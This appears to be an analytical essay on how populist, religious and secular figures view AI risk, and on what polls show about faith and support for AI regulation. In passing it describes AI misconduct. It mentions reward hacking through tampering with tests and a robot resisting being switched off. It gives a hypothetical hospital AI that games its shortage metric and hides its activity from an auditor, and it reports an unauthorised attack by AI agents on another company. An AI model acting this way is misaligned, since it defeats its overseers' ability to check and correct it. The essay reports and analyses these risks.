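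Sanders spoke first. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he said (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). He warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, surpass human intelligence and escape human control. He said that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties and called Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing". He nevertheless asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at their White House meeting the following week, to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. He also told AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who favour strict rules (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

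Bannon then called AI the defining issue of the time. "We're not doomers," he said, but he would not give the technology leaders "carte blanche", because "their arrogance is overwhelming". He said American citizens would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", language similar to Sanders's. But before turning to regulation at home, he wanted to deny China all American chips and technology, and to have Chinese nationals leave the laboratories and return to mainland China. He thought Congress would take too long to pass a law, so the president should act alone.

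Bannon said "We're not doomers" even though he had talked of summoning a demon and had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. He may have changed his mind, but more likely he was rejecting a label. "Doomer" usually means someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and Trump's allies were attacking such people. A person can think extinction unlikely and still want a ban because he finds even a small chance unacceptable or doesn't trust the men in charge.

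The two men's plans for China are partly compatible. Governments have often restricted an enemy's access to weapons while negotiating over them, and Sanders and Casar list export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad. The two men disagree about what the danger is. Expelling Chinese researchers might help if the danger is that China gets ahead. But if the danger is that nobody can control superintelligence, an American company with only American staff could still cause the disaster. A treaty would also need China's cooperation, which expulsions would make harder to get.

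Sanders wanted Trump to sign a treaty and Bannon wanted him to issue orders, but Trump had told the country the previous day that the danger was made up.

Stan reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, which may have influenced her. Casar thought they were "closer than ever to breaking the dam". But the assembly is poor evidence of a popular movement, because its 300 attendees had come to hear criticism of AI and a professional campaign group organised it.

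### Trump's hoax

The Trump administration had dismissed such warnings well before the assembly. In October 2025, Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had rejected talk of existential risk and that David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Trump was using AI to troll his opponents while some of his ardent supporters, such as Bannon, were growing uneasy about the technology.

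On Sunday 13 September 2026, Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were raising concerns about AI. He posted about it repeatedly on Monday, writing that AI needed no guardrail except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and warned "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. Another post, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, likened the idea of AI destroying humanity to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also mocked the idea of robots marching into American cities, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

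Trump's account is populist too, because he speaks for a winning nation and describes a hidden group of clever people who want to take its victory away. His allies named effective altruists as the culprits. They are partly right, because effective altruist donors have funded a good deal of research and campaigning on AI risk. But that doesn't explain the concern of Bannon, the pope or Pastor Hutchinson's congregation. The American Conservative says the White House's quick agreement on a single story looked less spontaneous than the public worry the story was meant to explain.

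Trump's one argument was to ask when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and he took the oddity as a sign of a hoax. But people usually think testimony against one's own interest deserves more belief. Vice President JD Vance had a better objection. In The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*, he calls the companies' requests for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse", apparently because large firms may want rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Large firms in other industries have sought such rules. But if Vance is right that the rules would help the companies, Trump is wrong that they would bankrupt them. Neither argument applies to Coxon, who gave up his job.

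Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, tried to make Trump's claim more defensible by saying Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". That is almost compatible with the view of Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the risk above 10%, since survival could still be the likelier outcome. Johnson didn't address the objection from people who want restrictions that a chance of that size is far too high. His main reason for opposing a moratorium was that China would overtake America.

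Trump's critics can easily use populist arguments against him, which gives both Sanders and Bannon a large opening. The New Republic reports that he has bought millions of dollars' worth of shares in technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and that he called opponents of data centres "backwards and poor", insulting poor people for objecting to a billionaire's building project.

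### Populists in other countries

Populist leaders elsewhere seem to talk about AI mainly in terms of work, investment and national power. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, leads Brothers of Italy, which many political scientists class as right-wing populist. In September 2023 she told the United Nations General Assembly that machines had once taken over physical work but now threatened to replace the human intellect, which could devastate employment. She called for global rules based on "algorethics", a term that Paolo Benanti, the papal adviser, has done the most to spread. Her warning was about replacement rather than extinction, which puts her closer to Pope Francis than to Bannon.

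Javier Milei, Argentina's president, also campaigned against a corrupt political "caste", but in 2024 he courted American technology companies by promising that Argentina would regulate AI lightly. He casts the state as the elite that holds people back, so he has little reason to see the companies as the enemy. Two leaders don't represent all the populist parties outside the United States, but both fit AI into a story about the people and the powerful without invoking the end of humanity.

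## Religious, populist and secular arguments compared

Meloni and Milei disagree about who will gain from AI, but neither of them needs a machine to escape human control. Researchers who fear that AI could end humanity usually do. Their argument has four premises:

1. Companies may build AI systems that are more capable than people.
2. The goals of these systems may differ from what their makers intended.
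3. Systems with such goals would have reason to resist correction.
4. People might then fail to regain control.

The second premise comes from how engineers make AI. They mostly train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing goals into it, so it may learn to score well without doing what they wanted. A system rewarded for writing code that passes tests, for example, might tamper with the tests. The third premise doesn't require malice or a fear of death. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so a capable enough robot has a reason to prevent that. The fourth premise depends on how fast the system works, whether it can copy itself, and how much people have come to rely on it.

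Any of these steps could fail. For instance, engineers may learn to train systems that accept correction. The argument therefore supports only a probability that people will lose control. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, will put the probability of losing control this way at about 6%. Someone who thinks one step is impossible will put it at zero, but may still expect people to lose control in some other way.

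In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* quotes their warning that they "could be close to automating AI research", after which AI might improve faster than people could understand or control it. That would lead quickly from the first premise to the fourth, because researchers would have little time to find and fix a mistaken goal. The signatories know the work well, but their warning about this risk is not a research finding.

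Supporters of the argument, including Sanders, also cite that month's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack is good evidence for the second premise, because nobody had authorised it, but weaker evidence for the fourth, because OpenAI eventually discovered the breach.

### Which premises the speakers need

Most religious leaders who discuss superintelligence accept the first premise or leave it open. Moore and Rodriguez told Trump that artificial general intelligence was approaching, while the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education called it hypothetical. Among believers, Jones (2025) comes closest to accepting the whole argument in *God, Humanity and AI*, an essay on a Seventh-day Adventist website. He cites a study relevant to the third premise, which found early signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication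 in advanced models. But he also writes that superhuman autonomous systems would be "by nature, uncontrollable", a much stronger claim than the secular argument makes. His source for it is a news article about OpenAI's plans.

Trump's posts deny the danger without saying which premise is false, and the argument doesn't need the marching robots he mocks.

On the second premise, religious speakers tend to ask a different question, which is whose values AI systems would be aligned with. Engineers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system's goals match the intended ones. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld raised the question in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar*. In a passage of his encyclical quoted by the magazine Palladium, Leo similarly says that calling for alignment is not enough unless people can openly discuss the ethical frameworks involved and hold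 them to shared standards of social justice.

This criticism would still apply if the engineers succeeded completely. Populists who fear oligarchs don't need the second premise either, since they fear an AI that does exactly what its billionaire owner wants. Anthropic sought the Church's advice on the "constitution" of moral principles for its models, according to Palladium. Good advice could improve the constitution, but it would not make a trained model follow it, and the second premise is about whether the model will.

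The third premise divides believers most sharply, because some, like Pastor Hutchinson, attribute ambitions to machines and others don't. Many religious warnings don't depend on that premise. Herzfeld argues that AI could make war too fast for people to take part in decisions. Religion Watch's *On/File* describes an appeal from Rome with a similar warning, that AI in nuclear systems could rush or replace human judgment in a crisis. In both warnings, the machines follow their instructions, and people lose control because they don't have time to exercise it. The dicasteries and Jones describe a slower loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another.

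The difference matters when legislators choose a remedy. Requiring a human to approve every missile launch, with enough time to think, would address much of Herzfeld's concern but do little about a system that deceives the person approving the launch.

The fourth premise appears in the evangelical letter to Trump. Business Report (2025) noted that the letter's warning about uncontrollable machines echoed the language of Silicon Valley's "AI doomers". Sanders also fears a mind beyond human control. Bannon, however, asked who would be in charge of AI, which assumes that somebody will be.

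### A machine without a soul

Many believers think a machine can't have a soul or true understanding. Leo writes that AI systems "do not understand what they produce" and have no moral conscience. Palladium traces this view to personalism, a philosophy developed in the twentieth century by the French Catholic thinker Jacques Maritain. In personalism, human dignity lies in a spiritual soul able to know and love God. A machine without a soul or true understanding may seem unable to be dangerous in the way the secular argument describes.

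In a hypothetical case, a hospital manager holds this view, and her hospital puts an AI system in charge of ordering medicines and rewards it for keeping the number of reported shortages low. The system learns that the number also falls when wards stop reporting, so it makes the reporting form harder to use. It then learns that its score drops whenever an auditor pauses it, so it starts hiding its activity from the auditor. By the time the staff notice, nobody remembers how to order medicines by hand.

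The system in this story doesn't need to understand what a medicine is. A chess program doesn't know what a king is, but it protects its king and beats grandmasters. The manager can therefore accept all four premises, as long as she takes a system's "goal" to mean the result its behaviour tends to bring about.

Her beliefs do affect what she thinks should happen next. She will blame the people who built and bought the system, and she will have no moral qualms about switching it off. Her beliefs could also make her more worried, because she thinks the machine has no conscience to restrain it when its training goes wrong.

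She could still resist the argument by claiming that long-term planning and deception need real understanding, so no machine will ever be good at them. Researchers can test that prediction without settling any question about souls, and it is harder to believe now that AI agents can break into another company's systems.

### Eight texts compared

The table below applies the five questions from the beginning to eight texts, two of them secular. One is the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), the call for a prohibition that Bannon, Moore and Benanti signed. The other, an open letter from 2023, called on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems and collected more than 33,000 signatures, according to *AI apocalypse?*, an Associated Press report (Fauria, 2025).

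| Text | What is in danger? | From what or whom? | How likely, and how soon? | What remedy? | Who should act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026) | Human dignity, work, the common good | Concentrated power; technology that excludes and dominates | Harm has already begun | Oversight, shared ethical standards, moral effort | Everyone, including governments, companies and communities |
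| Evangelical letter to Trump (May 2025) | Human control, work, "our way of life" | Uncontrollable machines; "nefarious actors" | No estimate, but general AI is approaching | An advisory council; victory with AI tools | Trump |
| Rome joint statement (October 2025) | Dignity, human judgment, control | Biased AI; AI that people worship; superintelligence | Some harm has begun; no date for superintelligence | Five principles and a "moral red line" | Companies, governments, people of faith |
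| Bannon interview (December 2025) | Self-government and, he suggests, humanity | "Tech bros" | It is happening now | Popular control of AI | The American people |
| Sanders speech (September 2026) | Jobs and human control | Companies in a race; AI that surpasses people | Close enough to "hit the brakes" | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Trump and Xi, by treaty |
| Trump's posts (September 2026) | America's lead in AI | A "conspiracy" against AI that pleases China | The AI danger is a hoax; the conspiracy is real | No guardrail except a strong, smart president | The president |
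| *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) | Livelihoods, freedom, dignity, control, survival | Companies that aim to build superintelligence | No probability; companies aim for the coming decade | Prohibition until it is safe and the public wants it | It names nobody |
| Open letter on a pause (March 2023) | Truth, jobs, control of civilisation | Laboratories in a race | No probability; the race is under way | A pause of at least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse |

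The arguments are vaguest about how likely the dangers are, which a reader would need to know to decide how much a remedy is worth. The dangers also look more alike than the proposed remedies, which range from an advisory council to a treaty.

The Future of Life Institute's involvement explains some of the resemblance. The institute released both secular texts, organised the assembly where Sanders spoke, and has the evangelical letter on its website. Those four rows are therefore poor evidence that different people independently reached the same view.

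### Providence and human extinction

Some believers reject the fear of extinction because they think God would not permit it, and they have biblical grounds. In Genesis, God promises after the flood never again to destroy every living creature, and Paul tells the Thessalonians that some believers will be alive when Christ returns. A Christian who takes these passages as guarantees will think AI cannot wipe out humanity before then.

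One reply is that the promise in Genesis covers what God will do, not what he will let people do to themselves. The dicasteries seem to take human self-destruction seriously, since they warn against "spiraling into self-destruction" and quote John Paul II's remark that humanity can turn the world into a garden or a pile of rubble. This reply is harder to apply to the apostle Paul's words, because they describe people who are still alive at the end.

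But even a firm guarantee that humanity will survive wouldn't protect most people. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, enough for some believers to be alive at Christ's return. The guarantee also wouldn't prevent people from losing control of AI and living on under it. So the objection is an argument against predictions of extinction, but it offers little reassurance about anything short of that.

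Randan Steinhauser, a Catholic, leads the faith coalition of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group. She treats the teaching that humans are made in God's image as a reason to act on superintelligence, not as a promise that all will be well. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, she said that people who believe this teaching, and who know what is happening, have a "moral obligation to stand up and fight for humanity".

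### AI risk as a secular apocalypse

Other critics say that the fear of AI is itself a religion. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College and wrote *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), told Fauria that early Christians expected a new world and glorious new bodies to live in. He said technologists expect much the same but have replaced God with "cosmic science laws". His argument fits the inventor Ray Kurzweil well. Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, and when asked, he conceded that AI was his religion.

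The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *AI & Religion* (2025) introduces a podcast in which the researcher Beth Singler discusses AI-assisted sermons, robot priests in Buddhist temples, and technology leaders who describe AI in spiritual terms. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* (2026) finds that people who expect AI to overcome death and people who expect it to end civilisation both use religious language.

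Geraci's comparison fits the hopes about AI better than the fears. "Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for revelation, and ancient apocalypses encouraged persecuted people by promising them something better. The argument that humans could lose control of AI doesn't include any such promise, such as a new body. Max Tegmark, who has warned about uncontrolled AI for years, thinks the scientific case for Kurzweil's ideas is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife. He calls the race to superintelligence a "pseudoreligious pursuit", which is nearly the same accusation Geraci makes, and he directs it at the people he is trying to stop.

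Still, some warnings about AI do sound like prophecy, describing a moment that will change everything and that only a few people can see coming. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's harmful effects, thinks people drawn to such ideas resemble those who join cults when the future frightens them. Geraci adds that Sam Altman stands to gain financially by saying that general AI is near. That is a good reason to distrust a company's claims about the first premise, but a weaker reason to distrust someone who resigned from such a company to warn people.

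Neither motive makes the four premises false. Engineers can test whether a system deceives its operators, but nobody can test the prophecies in the Book of Revelation in this way. Forecasts also help distinguish the secular argument from religious prophecy. If the decade ends without the disaster that Jacob Coxon fears, and people like him move the date, as failed prophets have often done, Geraci's comparison will be much more convincing.

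### Extinction and present harms

Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, accuses policymakers of "obsessing over science fiction". In CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, he argues that foundations aligned with effective altruism have channelled billions of dollars into preventing a rogue superintelligence, which he thinks distracts lawmakers from biased algorithms, stolen intellectual property and disrupted jobs. He cites Leo's encyclical in support because it identifies the immediate threat as a "culture of power" rather than what he calls a sentient supercomputer.

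Jensen is right that attention is limited. A senator who spends the morning on extinction can't spend it on software that rejects job applicants. But Jensen doesn't say how many hearings or bills lawmakers have given up for this reason, and it would take experiments to find out whether messages about extinction make people care less about present harms. Sentience is also irrelevant, as the hospital example showed.

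The Vatican has not made the choice that Jensen recommends. The dicasteries thought misuse by people was more pressing, but both they and Leo took the larger danger seriously.

Some people who study AI's present harms don't see existential risk as a distraction. Abeba Birhane, who directs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, joined Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark in an expert group on AI at the World Meeting on Human Fraternity in September 2025, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025). Their appeal to the pope and world leaders, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, says near the start that AI is already causing significant harm. Benanti, Bengio and colleagues, who drafted it, ask governments to protect a "right to live free from AI intrusion". Birhane's role in drafting it is limited evidence, because people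 who agree on an appeal may still disagree about how to divide a budget.

Some laws would address both kinds of harm. Jones wants to combine licensing, safety standards and liability. Liability law could make a company pay both when its chatbot harms a child and when its AI agents break into another firm. Jensen himself wants the government to fund better tests of how AI models behave in high-stakes areas such as national security, and those tests could produce evidence about the second premise. The overlap is limited, though, since a stronger copyright law would do nothing to keep a machine under control.

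### Agreement on a ban without agreement on reasons

Maritain, the personalist philosopher who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in the late 1940s, recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, provided that nobody asked them why. A ban on superintelligence can attract supporters in the same way. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* counts more than 850 public figures among the signatories of the October 2025 statement. They include both Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser (The Jakarta Post, 2025).

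People with different reasons for concern can agree on a ban more easily than on what to build, because each needs only one sufficient reason to support the ban. Their reasons matter again when someone has to interpret the ban or decide whether to lift it.

People who agree that AI models should be tested may disagree about which models should fail. In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies urged the president to test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official who designs the test would have to decide what counts as failure. A parent might want to reject a model that flirts with children, and a pastor might want to reject one that misrepresents his faith. A researcher worried about loss of control might pass both but reject a polite, accurate model that is good at avoiding shutdown.

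The coalition would also divide if scientists announced they could build a safe and beneficial superintelligence. Someone who had signed only because of the four premises would no longer object. Moore might still object, since he called such machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous, and Sanders wants a permanent ban. Leo thinks decisions about AI belong to human beings even when engineers have aligned it well. The statement postpones this disagreement by requiring strong public support as well as scientific agreement. In a religious country, the requirement for public support could keep the ban in place long after engineers were satisfied.

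Human enhancement would divide the coalition differently. Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes AI will speed up medicine enough for most people alive today to live as long as they want, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it. Some secular people who fear superintelligence share that hope and want AI to be safe partly so they can benefit. Jones sees an attempt to overcome death without God as a rival faith.

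Believers disagree about this among themselves. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian at Villanova University, said in the Council on Foreign Relations webinar that she doesn't see present-day humans as "the final end of evolution". She follows Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit scientist who thought humanity was still developing towards something greater. A drug that slowed ageing would test everyone's position. For example, the evangelicals who wrote to Trump want AI to cure diseases, and they would have to say whether ageing counts as a disease.

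Members of the coalition disagree about China because they fear different things. Someone who mainly fears foreign tyranny may support a ban only until there are signs that China is cheating, and then want America to build the technology first, but someone who fears loss of control wouldn't think that any safer. Randan Steinhauser says she often hears from Republicans that China will build it if America doesn't. Evangelicals insisted in their letter that America "must win", while more than 200 academics, innovators and Nobel laureates who signed a declaration in Rome in July 2026 wanted to "disarm the next arms race". According to Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI*, Leo's encyclical inspired them.

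The disagreement over AI that might be conscious may be the hardest to settle. Hinton expects religion to be in trouble if people create beings that can think for themselves, because the idea that humans are special and made in God's image "may go out the window". On Palladium's reading, Leo's view would survive the creation of such beings, because it rests on a capacity to know and love God that no amount of self-awareness would supply. Geraci thinks ChatGPT isn't even remotely conscious, but more people might come to believe that a later system is. Anyone who believed it could suffer might think it wrong to shut it down or retrain it against its will. A Catholic who shared Leo's view would have much less reason to hesitate, and so might be a more reliable ally for people worried about keeping AI under control than some of their secular allies.

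## What polls show about faith, fear of AI and support for regulation

Polls have so far only partly shown how many believers share their religious leaders' fears about AI. Pollsters have asked American Christians a good deal about AI in sermons and Bible reading, but much less about extinction or legislation. As a result, there is good evidence that many churchgoers worry about AI, but very little that their faith affects which AI laws they want. A very large survey of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections covered both religion and AI. AI mattered to many of those voters, but their answers don't show that this was related to their religion.

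Polls on AI measure four different things. Worry is a feeling that AI will do some kind of harm. Belief in a catastrophic risk is a judgment that the harm could include extinction or loss of control. Support for a policy is a view about what government should do, and salience is how much the issue affects a person's political choices. For example, a Baptist grandmother might worry that a chatbot will teach her grandson bad theology, but believe that God won't let machines destroy humanity. She might favour safety tests when a pollster mentions them, but vote based on grocery prices. A pollster who asked only about worry would count her as alarmed by AI.

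### What churchgoers worry about

In September 2025, Lifeway Research surveyed 1,200 American Protestant churchgoers online and 1,003 Protestant pastors by telephone. About 61% of the churchgoers agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity." The percentage comes from Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*, and the wording of the statement comes from Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

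That statement is about a religion rather than the human species, so a churchgoer could agree with it because she dislikes computer-written sermons, thinks chatbots are biased against Christians, or expects the Antichrist to use AI. The format may also have slightly raised the share who agreed, since people with no firm view tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. Christianity Daily reports that the same churchgoers split almost evenly on a more specific question, with 44% approving of pastors using AI to help prepare sermons and 43% opposing it.

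Lifeway Research found that 67% of churchgoers with evangelical beliefs were concerned, compared with 55% of those without. Concern also varied by education, from 67% among those with some college education to 56% among those with a bachelor's degree, and by region, from 63% in the South to 55% in the Midwest. Stronger or more conservative belief might make people warier of AI, but if the evangelical believers in the sample were more often Southerners without degrees, some of the 12-point gap may come from differences in region and education.

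Concern doesn't follow a simple pattern across denominations either. Presbyterians (64%) and Baptists (62%) were more likely to be concerned than Methodists (48%). Concern differed modestly by age and attendance. A third of churchgoers aged 30 to 49 said they were not concerned, compared with 23% of those aged 65 or over. Similarly, 31% of people who attend services one to three times a month were not concerned, compared with 26% of those who attend more often.

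Scott McConnell of Lifeway Research called caution "an instinctive reaction to new things" in Christianity Today's report on the results (2026). If he is right, some of this worry will fade as chatbots become familiar. Worry about losing control of AI might not, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet, and people would learn little about those systems from using today's products safely for years.

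Barna, a research firm that studies American Christianity, asked about more specific worries. In its survey, 83% of practising Christians, 94% of pastors and 74% of all American adults worried that AI could misinterpret Scripture, according to Christianity Daily's *Half of practicing Christians trust AI for spiritual growth*. Because the worry is common among all adults, many of whom seldom read the Bible, most of it probably reflects a general belief that AI gets things wrong. Faith might explain the 9-point difference between practising Christians and all adults.

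Barna's results also show a fear of replacement. Among practising Christians, 72% were concerned about AI replacing clergy, and 73% feared that relying on AI more could contribute to people losing their faith. Fewer pastors (63%) were concerned about being replaced, perhaps because they know better than their congregations how much of their work consists of hospital visits and funerals. The Brentwood Statement reflects the same concern, telling ministers that AI should never replace counselling.

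Yet more than half of these Christians would trust AI to help them feel content, find meaning or build relationships, and they trusted it more than their pastors or non-practising Christians did, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, called the data "genuinely confounding".

The two findings are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because one set of questions is about what AI might do to the church and the other is about what it might do for the respondent. Someone who tells a pollster she fears AI may support a ban on superintelligence but object strongly to a law that takes away the chatbot she uses every evening.

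Infinity Concepts and Grey Matter Research surveyed 1,039 American evangelicals, and about seven in ten called AI dangerous. "Dangerous" is a stronger word than "concerned", and it isn't limited to church life, but it covers fraud, unemployment and deepfakes as well as extinction. The result measures worry about AI in general. It doesn't show what evangelicals want Congress to do, or whether they are more worried than other Americans.

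### What the general public wants from government

A Future of Life Institute poll of American adults provides a baseline for judging whether believers hold unusual views on AI policy. Nearly two-thirds wanted developers to hold off on superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. People can hold that policy view without expecting a catastrophe.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults about AI that can feel and perceive the world from its own point of view. This subject is particularly important to believers because machines that seem conscious could divide people who now agree on restricting AI.

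Sixty-six percent of the public agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately, but only 31% agreed with a government ban, and 41% disagreed. When the question was about companies, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Some people apparently want companies to refrain from building this kind of AI without wanting the government to force them. A poll that asked only about companies would therefore overestimate support for a ban.

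In the same survey, 59% of the public thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. Support for a ban was only about half as high, so many people who see an added danger must either oppose a ban or have no view on one. The least divisive proposal was that developers should start putting safeguards in place now, which 85% of the public supported. But the statement didn't specify which risks the safeguards would address, so supporters could have had different risks in mind.

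These figures are less precise than the sample size suggests. Each person saw seven of the 14 statements about governance and risk, so roughly 410 members of the public answered each one, which gives a margin of error of about five points either way. Dreksler and colleagues collected the answers in May 2024, long before AI agents attacked Hugging Face or Leo XIV published his encyclical. They note that an earlier study of AI sentience found majority support for measures that did not get a majority in their survey, which is another reason not to rely on a single survey.

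AI researchers were warier of regulation than the public was. They split almost evenly on immediate regulation (41% for, 40% against), and 66% opposed a ban. But 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, compared with 70% of the public.

Questions about conscious AI may also mean something different to religious respondents. A Catholic who thinks no machine could have an inner life might support a ban on conscious AI because nothing would be lost, or oppose it because it outlaws something impossible. Many other people have similar doubts, and the typical member of the public in this survey put the chance that AI will never have subjective experience at 25%. A question about machines that escape human control would be easier for believers to interpret, because it doesn't require them to imagine a machine with something like a soul.

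Tables that split support for AI laws by religion are hard to find. National totals for regulation, pre-emption (federal law that overrides state AI laws) or a ban on superintelligence don't show whether evangelicals, Catholics or atheists differ. The obvious places to look for a breakdown are Pew, Gallup, AP-NORC, the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) and the Institute for Family Studies, which survey the public regularly, and several of which specialise in religion or family life. Lifeway and Barna ask mostly about church life, so their surveys don't supply the breakdown either.

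### Separating religion from party, age and education

Even a good table of poll results by religion could mislead, because religious and nonreligious Americans differ in many other ways, most importantly by party. In the 2026 US House elections, 38% of Protestants and other non-Catholic Christians voted Democratic, compared with 77% of people with no religion, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026).

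A poll can show a gap between religious groups that comes entirely from differences in party membership. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans support a law requiring licences for advanced AI, and that religion makes no difference within either party. If 40% of Christians and 80% of nonreligious people are Democrats, and the rest are Republicans, support for the law will be 58% among Christians and 66% among nonreligious people. A newspaper could truthfully report that support is eight percentage points lower among Christians, and readers would probably conclude that Christianity makes people less willing to regulate AI, even though Christians and nonreligious people in the same party support the law equally.

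Researchers deal with this by using regression, a statistical method that estimates how much an answer changes with religion among people who are alike in the other measured respects, called controls. For AI policy, the controls should include at least party, age and education. Age matters because older Americans tend to be more religious, and Lifeway's older churchgoers were less likely to say they were unconcerned about AI. Education matters because graduates were less concerned, and people with different jobs have different reasons to fear automation.

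Controlling for party can understate religion's effect, however, if religion is part of the reason people belong to a party. Two scholars quoted in *White Evangelical Support for Republicans Ticked Up Despite Blue Tsunami* (Mesa, 2026) explain white evangelicals' loyalty to Republicans differently. Ryan Burge, of Washington University in St. Louis, says the party's policies match their views. Andrew Whitehead, a sociologist at Indiana University Indianapolis, credits decades of work to bind them to the party, and says they see voting Republican as "their only 'Christian' option".

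If Whitehead is right, a churchgoer might become a Republican through church and then pick up from Trump the belief that AI risk is a hoax. Her religion would have affected her view of AI, but in a regression that controlled for party, the effect would appear to come from party alone. Researchers should publish the result both with and without that control. The influence of religion may lie somewhere between the two estimates.

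The average can also hide opposite effects in the two parties. Religious Republicans might support AI laws more than other Republicans do, perhaps because they have heard evangelical leaders warn about uncontrollable machines, while religious Democrats might support them less than other Democrats do. A single estimate for all believers could then be near zero, even though religion affected support in both parties.

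How researchers measure religion matters just as much. People can score high on one measure, such as attendance, and low on another, such as belief in God or membership of a denomination. In Billet's survey, expecting the world to end soon and expecting God to end it were associated with opposite attitudes to extreme action, so a researcher who combined them into one religiosity score could miss both effects.

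A regression of this kind can't fully establish cause, because believers may differ from other people in ways that nobody measured. Randomised message tests are better for showing whether religious language changes opinions. But a regression could still show whether religious people want stricter AI laws than similar people who aren't religious.

### How much AI mattered to voters in 2026

Companies train and run AI in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. In 2026, six large American news organisations shared an exit poll, the Voter Poll, run by the research company SSRS. In it, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to NBC figures reported in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. About 76% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community.

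Voters could call as many issues crucial or major as they liked, so a total of 56% is weaker evidence of salience than it may appear. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, which uses CNN's version of the data, reports that 62% of people who voted Democratic for the House called government corruption crucial and 59% said so of the cost of living. Fewer than three in ten called AI data centres crucial, similar to the share for immigration enforcement (28%).

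The pollsters asked people to choose the single most important issue facing the country from a list of the economy, the state of democracy, crime, foreign policy, healthcare and immigration. AI wasn't on the list, so the answers can't show how many people would have chosen it. Wisconsin voters in a pre-election Marquette University poll strongly opposed data centres, but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy among their concerns, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

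The question also does not separate opposition to the buildings from opposition to the technology. A farmer who fears for his water supply and an office worker who fears for her job could both call data centres crucial, and so could an electrician who wants one built. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of "being replaced by AI", along with lost livelihoods and rising energy prices. He did not include extinction among these fears. He may be right about many voters, but his organisation campaigns on AI risk and benefits from that interpretation.

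Opposition to data centres crossed party lines. Overall, 76% of voters opposed a local one, including 88% of those who voted Democratic for the House. Democrats won about 54% of the House vote, so roughly 62% of everyone else must have been opposed.

If fewer than three in ten Democratic House voters called AI data centres crucial, those who did were at most about 16% of the electorate. That is no more than about 70% of the 23% of all voters who gave that answer. The rest of that group, at least three in ten, voted for Republicans or minor candidates.

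Free Press Journal reports that 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten states, and that the industry lost all but one. These votes are stronger evidence of support for a policy than any poll, because they had consequences. But the measures were about where companies may build, and a town could ban data centres without slowing the development of superintelligence. The vote counts also don't show how religious people voted.

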